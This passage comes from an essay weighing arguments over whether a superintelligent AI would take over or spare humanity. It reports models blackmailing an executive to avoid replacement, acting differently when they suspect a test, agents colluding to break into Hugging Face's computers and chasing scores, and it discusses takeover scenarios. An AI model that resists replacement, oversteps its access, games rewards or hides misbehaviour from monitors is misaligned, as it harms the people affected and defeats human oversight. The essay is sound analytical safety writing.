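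This is the most important general objection because it denies the assumption that Gallow granted. But a goal can be far from random and still be wrong. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few tomatoes that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. Both learned from rewards that didn't quite match what people wanted. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how training works that people need to test on the most capable systems.

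Goertzel also argues that if powerful machines compete, those that freely build successors unlike themselves may beat those that insist on keeping their identity and goals. This weakens Omohundro's claim that machines would protect their goals, but it should worry Goertzel too, since the winners would have no particular reason to keep any friendly goals people had given them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the fear of AI taking control comes from confusing machines with animals. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals that benefited from dominance. A machine has no such ancestors, so it need not have a drive to dominate unless somebody builds one in.

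LeCun is right about the drive, but Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need one to resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues wrote partly to answer LeCun's charge of treating machines like people, and their proof doesn't assume that machines have instincts. LeCun's point is more reassuring about machines with small, short tasks, since a robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee gains little from fighting its owner. But it is less reassuring than it was in 2019, because companies now train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, in which people lie, compete and struggle to survive. A machine could learn to imitate this behaviour even if nobody wanted it to.

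### What AI systems have done so far

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (June 2025) tested 16 leading models from several companies. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and had a harmless goal. In the best-known test, it read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Models almost never tried blackmail when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's aims.

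The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. But nobody had told the models to protect themselves, and some acknowledged that blackmail was wrong and then tried it anyway. In a variant of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was a test.

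Three months later, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, reported an attempt to train such behaviour away. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information, then tested them on tasks designed to elicit both. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself improved their behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not suspect a test.

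In the most serious case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the real computers of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

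According to METR, the agents seem to have wanted mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. They weren't trying to rule anyone. But the incident fits Omohundro's pattern better than any laboratory test does, because a dull goal led hundreds of agents to cooperate in taking access they had no right to. It also fits the tomato example, since the agents apparently cared more about the score than what it was meant to measure. About 500 agents didn't take part, so the same system didn't always behave the same way.

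OpenAI later dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters reported in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision shows that a company can notice such a fault and cancel a launch because of it, but also that a leading laboratory couldn't correct the fault in time, over a year after "Agentic Misalignment" was published.

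Two other results from 2026 are more encouraging. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI agents that carry out research themselves, had mitigated ten targeted failures. Mitigating a known failure is easier than finding an unnoticed one, and a mitigated failure may still occur. But if AI agents can do much of this work, safety research might keep up with capability better than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model, as "low", though it is judging its own product and the rating doesn't cover later models.

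### What this can tell us about a far stronger machine

Bad behaviour in a current system proves that today's methods can produce it. The blackmail results are compatible with LeCun's claim that machines need no drive to dominate, but they refute the claim that models would never act against their operators without being told to. The tests also show that training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which counts against the idea that engineers have no influence over it.

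We can't tell from either result what a machine would do if it could win. Some of the models may have been acting out a familiar story about a desperate employee, and a more capable system might see through the story or have better options than blackmail. A machine could also behave well before a treacherous turn. Goertzel suggested experimenting on machines less intelligent than people to study when such turns happen, which could at least reveal warning signs.

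A model could pass every test and still misbehave on rare occasions. Suppose it misbehaves in 3 situations out of every 10,000. It would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 10,000 tests (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). If a company then ran a million copies on one task each, about 300 would misbehave. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations the model will meet. No company can test a model with a real chance to take over the world, and a model that recognises an imitation may behave differently.

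### Is human value fragile?

The machine's goals will surely differ from ours in some way, since even a machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned in Thorstad's loosest sense. The harm depends on how much of what we value can survive a mistake in the machine's goals.

In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argued that a small omission from a machine's values could ruin everything. A machine might share all our values except our dislike of boredom, then find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. He compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. His claim generalises the earlier example in which welfare was A × B and the machine ignored B.

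Language models have made one version of this worry look dated, because engineers no longer have to write down everything that people value. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, as the machine does in one of Russell's examples. GPT-4o refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and prevent suffering, although nobody had listed those conditions for it. Goertzel had similarly suggested in 2015 that an AI might absorb complex human values by dealing with people, without anyone writing them down.

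This is progress, because a machine that understands an instruction as people meant it is much safer than one that takes it literally. But GPT-4o's answer shows only what it knows about morality and how it replies to a philosopher. In "Agentic Misalignment", some models also knew that blackmail was wrong but tried it anyway. That fits the pessimists' view that understanding human values isn't enough.

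His phone number comparison is too pessimistic about ordinary differences in values. Your grandmother's values probably differ from yours in many ways, yet a world arranged to suit her might still be a pleasant place to live. The comparison is more convincing if the machine pursues its version of our values to extremes no person could reach, in circumstances unlike anything in its training. Two machines with the same small error in their values could therefore produce very different futures, depending on how hard each pursued its goals and whether people could still correct it.

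### Would it spare us a little sunlight?

Suppose the error is large, and the machine mainly wants something that has nothing to do with us. (Some successionists might still welcome its future, but most people would want to know whether they would live to see it.) A common argument for optimism is that the solar system has plenty of room for both. If the Earth has a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres and is *d* = 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, then the share of the Sun's light that falls on it is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

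π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar panels but left a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose less than one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. That is about a seventieth of a second of the Sun's output each year.

Yudkowsky answered this argument in a 2024 essay about why superintelligences would not spare Earth a little sunlight. He pointed out that the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do so just because you ask. Sparing our sunlight would likewise mean giving up a little energy, and a machine that can always use more will take it unless it has some reason not to.

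He also doesn't think we could trade our work for the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but that result assumes the stronger country can't take the weaker one's land and use it more productively. People could also be dangerous to the machine, because they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Leaving a gap in the panels wouldn't be enough to save us, since the panels would give off heat and the machine would need to make some effort to keep it from cooking the Earth.

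Suppose the machine gives a score of 1 to using all the Sun's energy for its own goal, gives proportionally less for using part of it, and adds a bonus *w* if humanity survives. Leaving us the sunlight that reaches Earth lowers its score by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it spares us if *w* is greater than that. If *w* is zero, it takes our sunlight, however small the gain. If it cares about us even one billionth as much as about its main goal, it spares us, because the bonus is more than twice the loss.

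Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned, thinks it quite plausible that the machine would care about people slightly. People built it and trained it on human writing, so it could easily pick up some concern for them. Humans similarly spend a little of their wealth protecting species that are of no use to them. The machine might also spare us as part of a bargain, or because it expected other powerful beings to reward it. But Greenblatt doesn't conclude that a takeover would be safe, because the machine might still kill huge numbers of people while fighting for control, when leaving them alone could lead to its defeat.

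Yudkowsky's best reply again relies on the fragility of value. The machine would need to care about people living as they would want to, and a slight concern for something a little different might not help. For example, if it cared slightly about smiling faces, it could make them with fewer resources without us.

The figure for sunlight also understates what a new superintelligence would give up by sparing us. Its first mines, factories and power stations would be on Earth, so Earth would be nearly everything it had. It could spare us by building elsewhere and expanding more slowly. If that delayed it by ten years and it expected to use the Sun for another 5 billion, it would lose about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of its total energy. That is over four times what it would lose by leaving us our sunlight, but still tiny. A patient machine with no rivals could therefore spare us with little loss, but one racing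 against other machines might not be able to wait.

Greenblatt's side seems to have the stronger case on whether everyone would die, because the pessimists are right only if the machine's concern for us is almost exactly zero or is aimed at the wrong thing. Neither side has good evidence about that. The argument about sunlight is a reason to doubt extinction, but hardly a reason to think we would keep control. Even if the machine spared us, we would live on whatever terms it chose, in the small part of the solar system it had decided not to use.

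### What should change a fair reader's mind

Someone who expects a machine's goals to turn out well should become more worried if models keep exceeding their authority as they become more capable, despite being trained not to. They should worry even more if models with excellent test results behave badly whenever they believe nobody is watching. A theorem about imperfect agents that learn from realistic training would also be much stronger evidence than one about perfect agents with shuffled rewards.

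A pessimist should become more hopeful if researchers could correctly predict a model's goals before training it. They could also run blind trials, in which one team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and another team tries to find it. If the second team nearly always succeeded, even with models that tried to hide the goal, good behaviour would be much better evidence of good intentions. The improvement OpenAI and Apollo Research found would also be more reassuring if it lasted when models couldn't tell a test from real work.

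Researchers could study the sunlight dispute on a small scale by giving agents long tasks in which avoiding harm to a bystander, whom the instructions never mention, would reduce the reward by a millionth. If the agents reliably gave up that millionth when they thought nobody would notice, the result would support Greenblatt's view, though only weakly, because people could still switch these agents off. If they regularly harmed the bystander to get the full reward, it would be harder to believe that a far stronger machine would leave us the sunlight.
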